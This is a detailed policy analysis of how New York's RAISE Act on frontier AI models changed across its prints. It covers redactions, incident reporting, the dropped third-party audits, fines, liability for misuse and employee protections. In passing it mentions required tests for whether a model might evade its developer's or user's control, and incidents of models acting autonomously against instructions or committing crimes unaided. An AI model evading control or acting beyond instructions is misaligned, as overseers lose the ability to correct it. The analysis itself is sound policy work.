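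The New York State Senate's text of the B-print has those two additions and no longer mentions national security. A company could still have redacted classified material, because federal law controls it. The B-print also made the public safety ground more specific, allowing redactions only "to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks". It changed the test for redactions from "reasonably necessary" to "necessary", which is slightly stricter on its face.

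The attorney general could see more than the public. Under the original print, a developer had to provide the complete protocol on request. From the A-print onward, the developer could withhold from state officials anything that federal law barred it from sharing with them. If a federal agency had helped a company test whether its model knew classified facts about nuclear weapons, the original print would have required the company to give New York any such details in its protocol, even though federal law forbade it. The amendment removed that conflict but still let the state see trade secrets.

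### Federal contracts and New York's reach

The original print dealt with federal secrecy partly by exempting products and services from its requirements to the extent that those requirements would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a developer's federal contract. The exemption covered only the work under that contract, so a company that sold the same model to the public would have had to comply for those sales.

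The A-print removed the exemption, which made the bill stricter in this respect. A developer with a Defense Department contract could still redact what federal law protected, but could no longer rely on the contract's terms alone.

The A-print also removed a clause saying that the bill did not apply where federal law preempted it. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter, applies whether or not the state law mentions it, so the deletion probably had no practical effect. A new severability clause was more useful to the state, since it would have kept the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

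The March text had no geographic limit. Eight trade groups and think tanks objected in a letter to legislative leaders, which the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They argued that the bill would regulate developers nationwide, whatever their ties to the state, and make New York "a de facto national regulator". The A-print limited the bill to frontier models with at least a partial link to New York.

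The clause looks like an answer to the letter, but nothing in the letter confirms this. The groups also gained little from the clause, because a company that offers a chatbot online would have to block New Yorkers to stay outside the limit, and few companies would give up that market. MultiState still expected the amended bill to create a de facto national standard.

### Plans, tests and incidents

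Some changes added duties. The original print already required a developer's protocol to cover tests for misuse and modification of a model, and for its use in creating another model. The A-print added tests for whether the model might "evade the control" of its developer or user, and whether it might become more dangerous when running with greater computing resources. Some models do better on hard problems when they have more computing time, so a test with little computing time can underestimate what a well-funded user could get out of the same model.

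The A-print also replaced two undefined terms in the passage on creating other models with defined ones. It changed "another foundation model" to "another frontier model" and "critical risk" to "the risk of critical harm".

A developer had to describe tests of whether its model could help create another frontier model. The B-print later narrowed this duty, perhaps by accident, when it stopped counting distilled models costing $5 million or less as frontier models. The duty then no longer covered tests of whether a model could help create a dangerous $1 million copy, though the duty to test for misuse might still have covered the copy.

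The most useful addition in the B-print concerned disasters that had already happened. The first two prints listed four kinds of safety incident:

- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested
- theft, escape or malicious use of its weights
- a critical failure of controls
- unauthorized use

Each listed event counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and the list did not include critical harm itself. Suppose a company released a model's weights under a license that allowed any use, and someone used the model's advice to make a pathogen that killed 200 people. The user would have been authorized, the model would have followed instructions, and controls might not have failed. The company might have argued that it had nothing to report. The B-print closed this gap by making "a known incidence of critical harm" a safety incident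 in itself.

But the same print narrowed the definition of critical harm, which no longer covered harm from a developer's "creation" of a model, only from its use, storage or release. For a harmful act by the model itself, the B-print required "no meaningful human intervention" where the earlier prints had said "limited". If an AI agent drained bank accounts while its owner approved each batch of transfers without reading it, the owner's involvement would be limited, but the developer could now argue that it was meaningful. The B-print also made it harder to attribute to the developer a harm that another person inflicted.

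The B-print also weakened the requirements for the written protocol. Earlier versions required the protocol to be detailed enough for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. The B-print required only that the protocol "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the law. A protocol could help a company's staff comply and still be too vague for an outsider to tell whether they had. Together with the loss of the yearly audit, this change made it harder to catch a company that published a good protocol and ignored it.

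The record-keeping requirements also became lighter. The first two prints required developers to record the tests used in "any assessment" of a frontier model, in enough detail for others to repeat them. The B-print covered only assessments that the law or the company's protocol required. If an engineer informally asked a model about toxins and got alarming answers, the company would not have had to keep a record. However, the broader rule might have discouraged informal experiments by requiring developers to document each one in full.

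The B-print also required a company to republish its protocol only if it made "material" changes. The company did not have to publish a new version to correct a typing error, but it would be the first to judge which changes were material.

### What every print kept

Neither round of amendments changed the wording of the ban on deploying a model when doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The definition of "deploy" changed slightly. The original print exempted uses that were "reasonably necessary" for training or evaluation, and the A-print exempted any use for those purposes.

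The ban was broader than some accounts suggested. No print of the bill made it depend on the developer's own findings, though MultiState described it as applying to a model that the developer itself "determines" would create an unreasonable risk, and Transformer wrote that it applied if a company's own tests found one. If a company tested carelessly and found nothing, the attorney general could still have argued that the risk was unreasonable. The definition of "deploying" also included the developer's own use of a model, though Zvi Mowshowitz read it as giving outsiders access.

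No version of the bill defined "unreasonable", and Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". The bill also offered no way to get a ruling in advance. The trade groups warned in their letter that developers might need "affirmative approval" before introducing a model, but no version required this. A company would have decided for itself whether to deploy a model, and defended that decision if the attorney general sued.

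The sponsors also kept the main thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, the exemption for academic research, and the ban on knowingly false or misleading statements in the required documents.

The 72-hour deadline for incident reports also stayed. It ran from when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The report needed only the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short, plain description. Some critics said that reporting would distract a company from dealing with the incident. Zvi Mowshowitz replied with a two-sentence sample report, which gave the date on which someone had gained unauthorized access to a model and said that the company was now more worried about it happening again. Such a report would take a few minutes to write, but deciding whether a break-in was "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk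 of catastrophe could take much longer.

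## Why third-party audits were removed

Until three days before it passed, the RAISE Act would have required every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor would have been the only outsider to see a company's test records regularly. The attorney general would have had a right to see only the safety plan and the auditor's report. On 9 June 2025, the B-print, an amended version of the bill, removed the audit requirement without replacing it.

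Bores had described the audit as a basic requirement from the start. In March he told City & State (2025) that a lab's safety plan "needs to be audited by a third party". According to a podcast listing for The Cognitive Revolution, the interview in which he called audits core to the bill came out on 20 May, less than three weeks before the B-print.

### How the audit would have worked

Under the New York State Senate's March text, the duty began on the day the law took effect or 90 days after a company first became a large developer, whichever was later. If that text had become law on 19 December 2025, the day Hochul signed the final bill, the duty would have begun on 19 March 2026 for companies that were already large developers. For a company that became one on 1 April, it would have begun on 30 June.

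The developer chose the auditor and hired it directly. The auditor was to check compliance with the section that held most of the developer's duties, including the safety plan, test records, safeguards and incident reports. The employee protections were in a different section, so the audit did not cover them.

An auditor could have checked much of this from documents. But the same section banned a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To judge compliance with that ban, an auditor would have needed staff who could assess for themselves how dangerous the model was.

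The developer had to give the auditor unredacted materials "as necessary" for the work. The auditor then had to write a report containing:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the company had taken to comply
- any violations the auditor had found, with recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it had given the senior staff in charge of compliance enough power
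- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer had to publish the report and send a copy to the attorney general. It could redact both versions on the same grounds as the safety plan, but the attorney general could ask for the full text. The developer had to keep an unredacted copy while the model was deployed and for five years afterward.

Suppose a company promised in its plan to test whether each new model could help someone make pathogens, but released one in February without the test to catch up with a rival. In November an auditor compares the plan with the test records and finds the violation. The auditor reports it, along with whether the executive responsible for compliance knew about the release and could have stopped it. The company publishes the report, perhaps with some technical details blacked out, and the attorney general can ask for the rest and sue.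 By then the public would have been using an untested model for nine months, because the audit was yearly and did not have to come before a release, so its main value would have been as a deterrent.

The A-print kept the audit clause. The B-print removed it, but the New York State Senate's text of the B-print still required a safety plan to enable "the large developer or third party" to comply with the law, although the law no longer gave any third party a duty.

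### Gaps in the clause

The March text did not define "third party" or list qualifications for auditors. It called for an "independent" audit, which would probably have ruled out a developer's subsidiary. But it did not clearly rule out a firm that owned shares in the developer, or one that earned most of its income by selling the developer other services. It also did not stop a developer from tying the auditor's fee to a favorable result.

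The bill required auditors to follow "best practices" but named no organization to define them. An auditor could have spent a week reading documents or three months repeating the company's tests, and claimed to meet the standard either way.

The clause also left unclear how much an auditor could see. "Materials" surely included the full safety plan and the test records, but a developer could have argued that the word did not include the model itself. Without access to the model, an auditor could not have repeated the tests. The clause did not say who would settle a dispute about what was necessary.

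The bill set no deadline for finishing or publishing the audit report. It banned developers from knowingly making false or misleading statements in the required documents, but the ban did not mention auditors. The attorney general could act on violations the auditor found. The auditor also had to recommend improvements, but the developer could ignore any that went beyond the law's minimum requirements.

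### The case for audits

Bores's main argument for audits was that the bill let companies write their own safety plans and choose their own tests. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the state was "largely letting the companies grade their own homework", with two checks on them. One was the requirement that a plan be reasonable, so a company could not write that it didn't care about safety and then comply with that. The other was the audit, which would show whether the company had followed its plan and best practices. The B-print removed the audit and left the attorney general to enforce the reasonableness requirement, though the office would have had little routine information about what happened inside a company.

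Bores compared the audit to SOC 2, a common type of report in which an outside accountant assesses how well a company protects data. SOC 2 auditors consider a company's size and risks rather than follow a rigid checklist. He said every company his bill would cover already required SOC 2 reports from its own suppliers, so the process would be familiar.

The comparison with SOC 2 audits answers the complaint that audits are a strange or unreasonable demand, but it is weaker evidence that the audits would have worked. SOC 2 auditors work from published criteria and have years of practice with ordinary security controls. Nobody had comparable experience judging whether a frontier model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

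Bores also cited precedents for audits. He pointed to the companies' voluntary commitments, which did not go quite that far, and said that European rules included audits and that the expert group Governor Newsom set up in California had supported them.

Audits could also ease the competitive pressure to cut testing by giving each company some evidence that the others were keeping to their plans. The sponsor's memo for a later audit bill makes this point and also notes that the attorney general may lack the staff to investigate every company. Audits move much of the cost of checking from the state to the developers.

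### Doubts about cost and effectiveness

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised the most serious doubt, that auditors might end up serving the companies they were supposed to check. He had interviewed people from several organizations that test AI models, including Apollo Research and Palisade, and thought they were sincere about safety. But they needed access from the companies to do their work, and he had noticed how carefully they spoke in public for fear of losing it.

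The RAISE Act would have given auditors a legal right to see materials, which those organizations lacked. But a developer could have replaced a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Bores agreed that this was "a real risk". He said that with an open market and no government licensing of auditors "there is always that chance of regulatory capture", and that he would rather watch for the problem than legislate ahead of it.

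He also said that the bill's ban on retaliation would protect the auditor. This was partly true. The bill's employee protections covered contractors who assessed the risk of critical harm for a developer, so an auditor who went to the attorney general could have claimed them. But a developer could have hired a different auditor next time and given any of many innocent reasons. The B-print removed those protections too.

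Cost seems a weaker objection. The bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, and Bores thought there were fewer than ten of them, or perhaps slightly more. If an audit cost $1 million a year, to take an illustrative figure, that would be less than 1% of what each company had spent on this computing. The companies might have worried more about security, because an auditor would have seen unredacted descriptions of how they guarded their model weights, and the clause placed no duty of confidentiality on the auditor.

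A bad audit could also falsely reassure people. If the auditor mostly checked that documents existed, the public might take a clean report as proof that a model was safe. That risk is a reason to write the audit clause more carefully, and it is at least as great with a safety plan that nobody outside the company checks.

### Who gave which reasons

The closest thing to a stated reason comes from MultiState, which wrote in the week after the vote that the audit requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. It did not say who held those concerns or say that they had persuaded the sponsors. The same article gave Bores's explanation for dropping the employee protections, but not for dropping the audits.

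On 24 June, Bores appeared on Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025) to discuss the bill and how it was, in the words of the episode description, "curtailed during the amendment process". In the Assembly debate on 12 June, he had answered complaints about the burden on companies by citing an opponent's memo, which estimated that compliance would take one full-time employee. That answer doesn't explain why the audit requirement was removed, because the bill he was defending no longer contained it.

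Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*, published in May 2025, quoted a letter in which industry groups and their allies objected to "unworkable burdens on technology developers". They were objecting to the bill as a whole, and Bores's own account of his talks with industry does not link the audit to any company's request. The complaint may still have contributed to the amendment, since an audit would have been one of the heavier duties.

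The timing suggests a concession to get the bill passed. The sponsors removed two of the bill's four advertised requirements in one reprint, on the last day that allowed a vote on 12 June without a message from the governor. If vague wording had been the only problem, they could have defined an auditor or banned conflicts of interest. But rules for a new kind of auditor are hard to write in a few days, and deleting the clause was quick. The sponsors may have had both reasons.

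### The California report

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group Bores had mentioned in May, published its final report on 17 June, five days after the vote. MultiState noted that the report recommended third-party audits and called transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare".

The report came too late to affect the vote, but the sponsors already knew its argument. The group had published a draft in March, and Bores cited its support for audits while his bill still required them. So unfamiliarity with the expert case for audits does not explain why the legislature dropped them.

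The report is good evidence that specialists outside New York thought independent scrutiny worthwhile, but it is weaker support for the audit clause that the sponsors deleted. Assessing a model's risks means examining what it could do in the wrong hands. The RAISE Act's auditor would have checked whether a company was obeying the law, which covered paperwork, staffing and deadlines as well as risk. A state could accept the report's reasoning and still want a different kind of audit from the one in Bores's bill.

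### A mistaken press release

The Assembly's press release of 13 June still described an outside review of the safety plan, although the text the Assembly had passed the day before required none. Gounardes was more accurate in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), where he said that the largest companies would have to have a safety plan.

Others made the same mistake as the Assembly. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, told readers that "a qualified third party" would need to review safety plans. Its summary also said that companies would report incidents to both the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. That final version of the incident rule appeared only in the B-print, which had removed the third-party review. The law firm Jones Walker also listed third-party audits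 among the duties in the bill.

The error in the press release may have come from an older summary, because Bores had been describing the bill as a list of four requirements since March. The mislabeled A-print on the Senate's website, which still had the audit, may have added to the confusion. The error mattered because readers would have believed that someone outside the company would review the plan before the public relied on it. Even the earlier prints had not required that, since their audit was yearly and could come after a model's release.

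### Audit proposals since 2025

The changes Hochul negotiated did not restore the audit requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that neither New York's final law nor California's required audits, and predicted that safety advocates would try to add them. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended law instead requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company that involved none can comply by disclosing that.

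Gounardes tried to restore the audit on 15 May 2026 with a new bill, S10373 (New York State Senate, 2026), which fills many of the gaps in the 2025 clause. The bill calls the auditor a "third party verifier" and uses the amended law's term for the safety plan, "frontier AI framework".

| | RAISE Act, original print | S10373 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | All the main duties in the bill | The developer's own framework, its redactions and its statements about catastrophic risk |
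| Who may do it | A "third party", with no listed qualifications | Until 2029, a firm with no financial stake in the developer or the reverse; from 2029, only a firm that the state has accredited |
| Payment | No rule | May not depend on the result |
| Access | Unredacted materials "as necessary" | Everything sent to the state, unredacted versions of published documents, and other materials reasonably necessary |
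| Publication | Developer publishes the report with redactions | Verifier publishes a summary within 60 days |
| Full report | Attorney general may see it on request | Attorney general and the state's AI oversight office may see it on request |

The oversight office would have until July 2028 to write accreditation rules. A verifier would need expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models, and the office could bar its employees from taking a job with a developer for some time after they left. These provisions address the worry about capture that Bores had wanted to leave for later, but they don't remove it, because the developer would still choose and pay the verifier.

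The 2026 bill requires less in one respect. The verifier would mainly check whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The verifier would have to point out where the framework needed more clarity or detail, but would not have to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. That makes the work easier to define and do. The bill would also exempt the full reports from the state's freedom of information law, so the public would see only summaries.

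In a memo that appears on Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, Gounardes says the RAISE Act left "a significant gap" because it has no mechanism to verify that companies follow their plans. Without one, he argues, disputes about compliance "play out in the press". He compares the proposed check to an audit of a company's financial statements. The memo does not mention that his own 2025 bill had contained an audit requirement, and it lists the prior legislative history as "None". It also gives no cost for verification.

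The bill has made little progress. Smith Moses lists no cosponsors and one action in the Senate, the referral to the Committee on Internet and Technology. The Assembly's version, A11636, is with the Committee on Science and Technology, and the New York State Assembly's text lists Jordan Wright as its sponsor. Both bills will lapse when the legislature's two-year session ends at the end of 2026, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce them.

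In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), so the objections of 2025 did not prevent an audit requirement there. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and until then there will be no evidence from Illinois on what they cost or whether they find problems. That delay and the long accreditation timetable in Gounardes's bill suggest that lawmakers doubted enough qualified auditors were ready. By contrast, the RAISE Act's original print would have required audits as soon as it took effect.

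Some proposals in Congress would have the government do the checking itself. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These evaluators would not depend on the companies for fees, but the government would have to find and pay people with the necessary skills. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not have required evaluators to be licensed, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

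## How liability and penalties were narrowed

Without an audit, enforcement depended on the attorney general's power to sue. The attorney general could seek a fine when a developer violated one of its duties, even if no one was harmed. No version of the bill required developers to compensate the victims of a disaster, who would have had to sue for damages under other laws. The bill's rules on misuse by third parties determined which disasters counted as critical harm, and therefore which risks a developer had to plan for and which events it had to report.

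Under the bill, a company could therefore be fined for releasing a frontier model without a safety protocol even if the model never hurt anybody, but not for a criminal later using its model to kill 200 people if the company had met every duty.

Opponents often did not make these distinctions. In a letter to the Assembly's leaders on 3 June, CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wrote that the bill required developers to "be held liable for the actions of third parties". No print of the bill said that, but a developer could be fined for failing to guard against misuse. The B-print, released on 9 June, made such a failure harder to prove.

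### From a percentage to a fixed amount

The New York State Senate's original print, from March, allowed fines of up to 5% of the total compute cost of training the developer's frontier models for a breach of the main duties, and up to 15% for any later violation. The A-print replaced these percentages with limits of $10 million and $30 million, which the B-print kept.

The two formulas give the same limits for a developer with $200 million in compute costs, because 5% of that is $10 million and 15% is $30 million.

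| Total compute cost | First violation: original print | First violation: A-print and B-print | Later violation: original print | Later violation: A-print and B-print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| $200 million | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $10 million | $150 million | $30 million |

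Only companies that had spent more than $100 million counted as large developers, so the change raised the limits only for those that had spent less than $200 million, and it at most doubled them. It lowered the limits for companies that had spent more than $200 million, by 80% for a company at $1 billion and by more for those that had spent more. Under the percentages, the limits would also have risen with every frontier model a company trained.

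The trade groups that had objected to the bill's national reach also opposed the percentages. Their letter of 12 May, R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), argued that tying fines to computing and "personnel headcount" would penalize the resources that AI research needs. The bill didn't tie any fine to headcount, though the groups may have meant the penalty of up to $10,000 for each employee a company retaliated against.

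The Assembly's A-print dropped the percentages four days after that letter. The complaint may have had some effect, although four days is not long to redraft a bill and the sponsors could already have decided on the change. The groups also warned that the bill would fall hardest on "upstart model developers", yet the fixed amounts raised the possible fine only for the smallest companies the bill covered.

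The percentages also had a practical flaw. They applied to the compute cost "as reported by the large developer", and that report was due with the yearly audit. If the attorney general had sued before a company filed its first report, there would have been no figure to take 5% of. A company that understated its costs would also have lowered its maximum fine, though a knowingly false report was itself a violation.

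None of the prints defined what counts as a single violation. If a company released three models in turn without the required safeguards, the maximum penalty under the later prints would be $70 million if each release was a violation ($10 million for the first and $30 million for each of the others), but only $10 million if the three releases together were one violation. The B-print added that the amount should depend on the severity of the violation, which would help a company that had filed a report a day late.

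Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, compared $30 million to what companies had recently paid to settle lawsuits with Donald Trump. Bores said companies would make decisions about risks to society on that scale separately from a bill whose fines were "in the 8 figures", and he didn't argue that the fines alone would change a company's mind.

Under every print of the bill, the attorney general could seek an injunction, for instance one that barred a company from offering a model until it had proper safeguards. The lost revenue could cost the company much more than a fine, and the limits on fines did not apply to it. After the vote, Hochul's negotiations cut those limits again, to $1 million and $3 million, stakes that New York Law Journal (2025) called "modest".

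### When someone misuses a model

Under the first two prints, a harm inflicted by another person counted as resulting from the developer's activities only if those activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. The New York State Senate's B-print instead required that the activities were a substantial factor, that the misuse was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and that the harm was preventable.

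Suppose a company publishes the weights of a frontier model that it has trained to refuse questions about chemical weapons. A man who has failed for a year to make a nerve agent downloads the model and removes the refusals with cheap fine-tuning. He uses the model to find his mistakes, then makes the agent and kills 120 people.

Under the original test, the attorney general would need to show that the release made the attack substantially easier or more likely. The man's year of failure would be good evidence of that. It wouldn't matter whether the company could have foreseen or stopped him.

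Under the B-print, the same evidence would probably show that the release was a substantial factor. Foreseeability would be harder to prove. The company could argue that millions of people downloaded the model and one of them committed mass murder, so the attack was a possible but hardly a probable consequence of the release. The attorney general would have a better answer if the company's own tests had shown that the model could correct a chemist's errors and that anyone could remove its refusals in an afternoon. The bill required the company to keep records of its tests, and those records could become the main evidence against it.

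The attorney general would also have to point to something the company could reasonably have done. For example, it could have removed material on chemical weapons from the training data, or offered the model only through its own website, where it could watch for suspicious requests. The company might reply that removing the material wouldn't have worked and that offering the model only through its website would have meant giving up open release.

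If that last argument is right and no safeguard can stop people from misusing a model once its weights are public, then on a literal reading nobody could have prevented the harm, so it isn't a critical harm. The ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm would then not cover such a model. A court would probably avoid this result by treating a decision to keep the weights private as a security measure, but the text doesn't specify this.

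The word "probable" is also a poor fit for the kind of disaster the bill was about. Labenz pointed out on the podcast that a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people amounts to 100 expected deaths. A regulator might well call that risk unreasonable, but it is difficult to call the pandemic a probable consequence at those odds.

The new conditions also affected reporting. The bill required companies to report a "known incidence of critical harm" to the state within 72 hours, so a company whose model had played a part in an attack would have had three days to decide whether it could have foreseen and prevented the attack. If it decided that it couldn't have, it might have concluded that it had no critical harm to report, although the attack could still have qualified as another kind of safety incident.

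### Objections to the old test and the new one

In a letter of 3 June, CCIA had objected to making developers answer for "unforeseeable uses of their software". CCIA argued that if a mechanic modifies an engine and it explodes, the mechanic is liable, not the engine's maker. The B-print largely met this objection. Under its conditions, the maker would be liable only if the mechanic's work was a probable consequence of selling the engine and a better design could have prevented or limited the explosion.

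Critics then turned to the new wording. On 10 June, the day after the B-print came out, the AI Alliance (2025), which speaks for open-source AI developers, complained that the bill rested on "untested concepts", namely whether a developer could reasonably foresee and prevent harmful uses. A week later the trade association NetChoice asked Hochul for a veto. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger (2025), wrote in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that nobody holds a software company liable when a criminal writes a fraudulent letter on a word processor. He objected both to liability for "unforeseen, creative misuses" and to having to predict "reasonably foreseeable" ones.

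Foreseeability is an old idea in negligence law, but no court had applied it to a model that can do almost anything a user asks. Bores had defended the bill's other uses of "reasonable" by arguing that lawmakers can't specify everything in advance and that the reasonable person is a well-established standard. Still, the critics had a point that a company may have to spend a lot on lawyers before it learns what a court thinks it should have foreseen.

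The new conditions at best partly addressed the concerns of open-model developers. The AI Alliance argued that these developers don't control how others use their work, and would be liable "for scenarios they cannot prevent". The B-print did not hold developers responsible for harms they truly couldn't prevent, but the two sides disagreed over whether keeping the weights private counts as a way of preventing harm. Bores said on the podcast that the bill was neutral between open and closed models and that a company should weigh the risks of either. He asked whether there was any capability that people should not release openly. Anyone who answered yes had accepted that there was a limit, he said, and the bill let companies decide where theirs was. Labenz liked the argument but thought a neutral rule would still make open release harder, because a company can't take back weights it has published.

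CCIA still objected after the changes. In January 2026, it told New York legislators that the act made developers liable for what third parties did, using the same words as before the B-print (CCIA, 2026).

### Crimes that a model commits on its own

The bill's other route to critical harm was a model committing a crime largely by itself. Labenz called this "automated crime", a phrase Bores liked and said he would use from then on. For this route, the B-print changed "limited" human intervention to "no meaningful" human intervention.

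Bores had explained the earlier wording in the interview. He wanted to protect developers when a determined user manipulated a model into breaking some obscure law. But if he could "just tell it to do a thing" and the model largely did it, he said, the bill should cover that sort of risk.

The new wording may not cover his own example. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to take as much money as it can from a certain bank, and it takes a billion dollars while the user sleeps. One instruction is clearly limited intervention, but it is less clear whether it is meaningful. The attorney general could argue that the user did nothing during the crime. The developer could argue that choosing both the crime and the victim is about as meaningful as an intervention can be.

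The B-print also dropped "creation" from the definition of critical harm, so a developer could argue that it was not responsible for a disaster that occurred while it was still training a model. The effect was probably small, because the definition still covered storage and use. A company that trains a model also has to store it, and testing a model is arguably a use.

Few people seem to have noticed these edits. MultiState's account of the June amendments covered only the loss of the audit and the employee protections. After the vote, Morgan Lewis still described the bill as containing the words "limited" and "creation".

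### Contracts and affiliated companies

The first two prints voided any contract provision that waived liability arising from a violation of the bill, or that shifted that liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. This applied even to standard terms that a customer can only accept or refuse.

A developer's terms might require business customers to reimburse it for any fines connected with their use of its model. If the state fined the developer $10 million for inadequate safeguards and the developer billed a hospital chain, the chain wouldn't have to pay under the first two prints. The B-print removed the clause that protected customers from such terms, so whether the chain had to pay would depend on general contract law, and a court might still refuse to enforce the term.

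CCIA had devoted half of its letter to this clause. It said that companies normally settle by contract who pays when a customer does something unexpected, and that large customers negotiate these terms in detail. Open-source developers never deal with most of their users, so they rely on a release from liability in the license. CCIA traced these releases at least to the first GNU General Public License, a standard open-source license, and wrote that without them open-source developers "cannot function".

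This exaggerated what the clause did. It voided only waivers of liability for violating the RAISE Act, and the act's main duties fell on a few very large companies. Software licenses would have protected ordinary programmers as well as before, and would still have protected large developers against claims over ordinary bugs. CCIA's general point about contracts is reasonable where the customer is better placed to control a risk. It is weaker for these fines, because a customer such as a hospital can't write a developer's safety protocol or run its tests.

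Six days after CCIA's letter, an amended print of the bill dropped the waiver clause and rewrote the test for misuse. The clause and the test were CCIA's only two new complaints, so its letter is a more likely source for these amendments than the May letter is for the change in fines, though other companies may have privately asked for the same changes. National Law Review also reported critics' complaint that the bill took away existing legal protections against misuse by third parties. That complaint fits the waiver clause but not the text that passed.

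The B-print also dropped a clause on affiliated companies. A developer might put a $300 million model into a subsidiary with little money of its own, so that the state could win a $10 million fine and collect almost nothing. The first two prints required a court to disregard the corporate structure and hold the affiliates jointly liable if it found that the companies had set up the structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that the structure would frustrate recovery. The state could then collect the whole fine from any of them.

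Without the affiliate clause, the state would have had to rely on the general power of courts to look behind a sham company. Courts use that power sparingly and at their discretion, whereas the clause was mandatory. The attorney general could still have argued that a parent and its subsidiary were a single developer, because the bill defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Neither CCIA nor the May coalition had raised the affiliate clause in its letter. Its removal is harder to explain than that of the waiver clause, because it would not have hurt a company that had no plan to hide behind a subsidiary.

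### What injured people could still do

The first two prints did not say whether victims could sue a developer for violating the bill. Courts sometimes infer such a right when a statute is silent, but they tend to be reluctant when the legislature assigns enforcement to a public official, as it did here. The B-print settled this by stating that nothing in it established "a private right of action associated with violations".

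This barred only suits brought under the act itself. Under every print, the act's duties were in addition to those in other laws and did not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". In the nerve agent case, the families of the 120 dead could still sue the company for negligence. They would have to show that it owed them a duty of care, that it released the model carelessly, and that its carelessness caused the deaths. The B-print's three conditions only defined a term in the act, so they would not bind the court, but a judge would ask similar questions about the killer's role in the deaths.

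Damages in such a case could far exceed a fine. If a jury awarded, for example, $2 million for each death, the total would be $240 million, compared with a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation. The families would receive the damages, while the fine would go to the state. A release in the model's license wouldn't stop the families from suing, since they never agreed to it.

The act could have helped the families indirectly. If the company had published a protocol promising certain tests and then skipped them, the families could offer the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. The company would object that they were in effect suing over a violation of the act, and the B-print doesn't settle that dispute. A published audit report would have been even better evidence, but the same print had removed the audit.

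A product liability claim would be more difficult. Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for a defective design or a missing warning, sometimes without proof of carelessness. The families would first have to persuade a court that downloadable weights are a product, which is far from settled. The company could then argue that the killer had substantially altered the model after its release by removing the refusals. New York law has long allowed that defense for machinery, and the defense resembles CCIA's example of the mechanic. The families' best reply would be that a model whose safeguards are so easy to remove was defective from the start.

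The B-print also added a clause preserving a developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm from a critical harm or a violation. The clause would help little against a fine for having no protocol, because the developer had to have one regardless of what anyone else did. It would matter more in a dispute over whether the developer had caused a disaster, but defendants in injury cases can already blame someone else, so the clause mostly confirmed existing law. It was also carelessly drafted, because it provides that nothing in "this subdivision" prevents the defense, but the subdivision contains only that sentence.

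## Why protections for employees were removed

The sponsors removed the employee protections in the same reprint as the audits, but Bores gave a reason for removing the protections, as he had not for the audits. MultiState quoted him as saying his office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the whistleblower section. The two texts mostly support this view, but the removed section would have protected some people and some warnings that the Labor Law does not.

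### What the section protected

The New York State Senate's original version of the bill barred large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed information, or threatened to disclose it, to the company or the attorney general. It also barred developers from preventing such disclosures. Employees were protected if they had "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", even if the developer had broken no law.

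The term "employee" covered ordinary staff and corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors who worked on the risk of critical harm. A professor who advised a lab on biosecurity for free would have counted. The ban also applied to any contractor that did this work for the developer, so a testing firm could not have punished its own staff for speaking up.

An employee harmed by a violation could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is under way. The attorney general could seek a longer-lasting order and a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee who suffered the retaliation.

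Developers also had to post notices of these rights where employees would see them. The New York State Senate's A-print added a requirement to inform new employees when they started work, and existing employees within 90 days of the law taking effect or the company becoming a large developer.

The New York State Senate's B-print deleted the whole section and the $10,000 penalty. Employees still had their rights under other laws, including the Labor Law.

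The employee protections were already gone when the legislature voted, though Cooley dates their removal to the 2026 amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) identifies the bill Hochul signed as the B-print. Cooley seems to have worked from the A-print, because only that version combined the old $5 million test for large developers with the fines of $10 million and $30 million that Cooley describes.

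### The Labor Law after 2022

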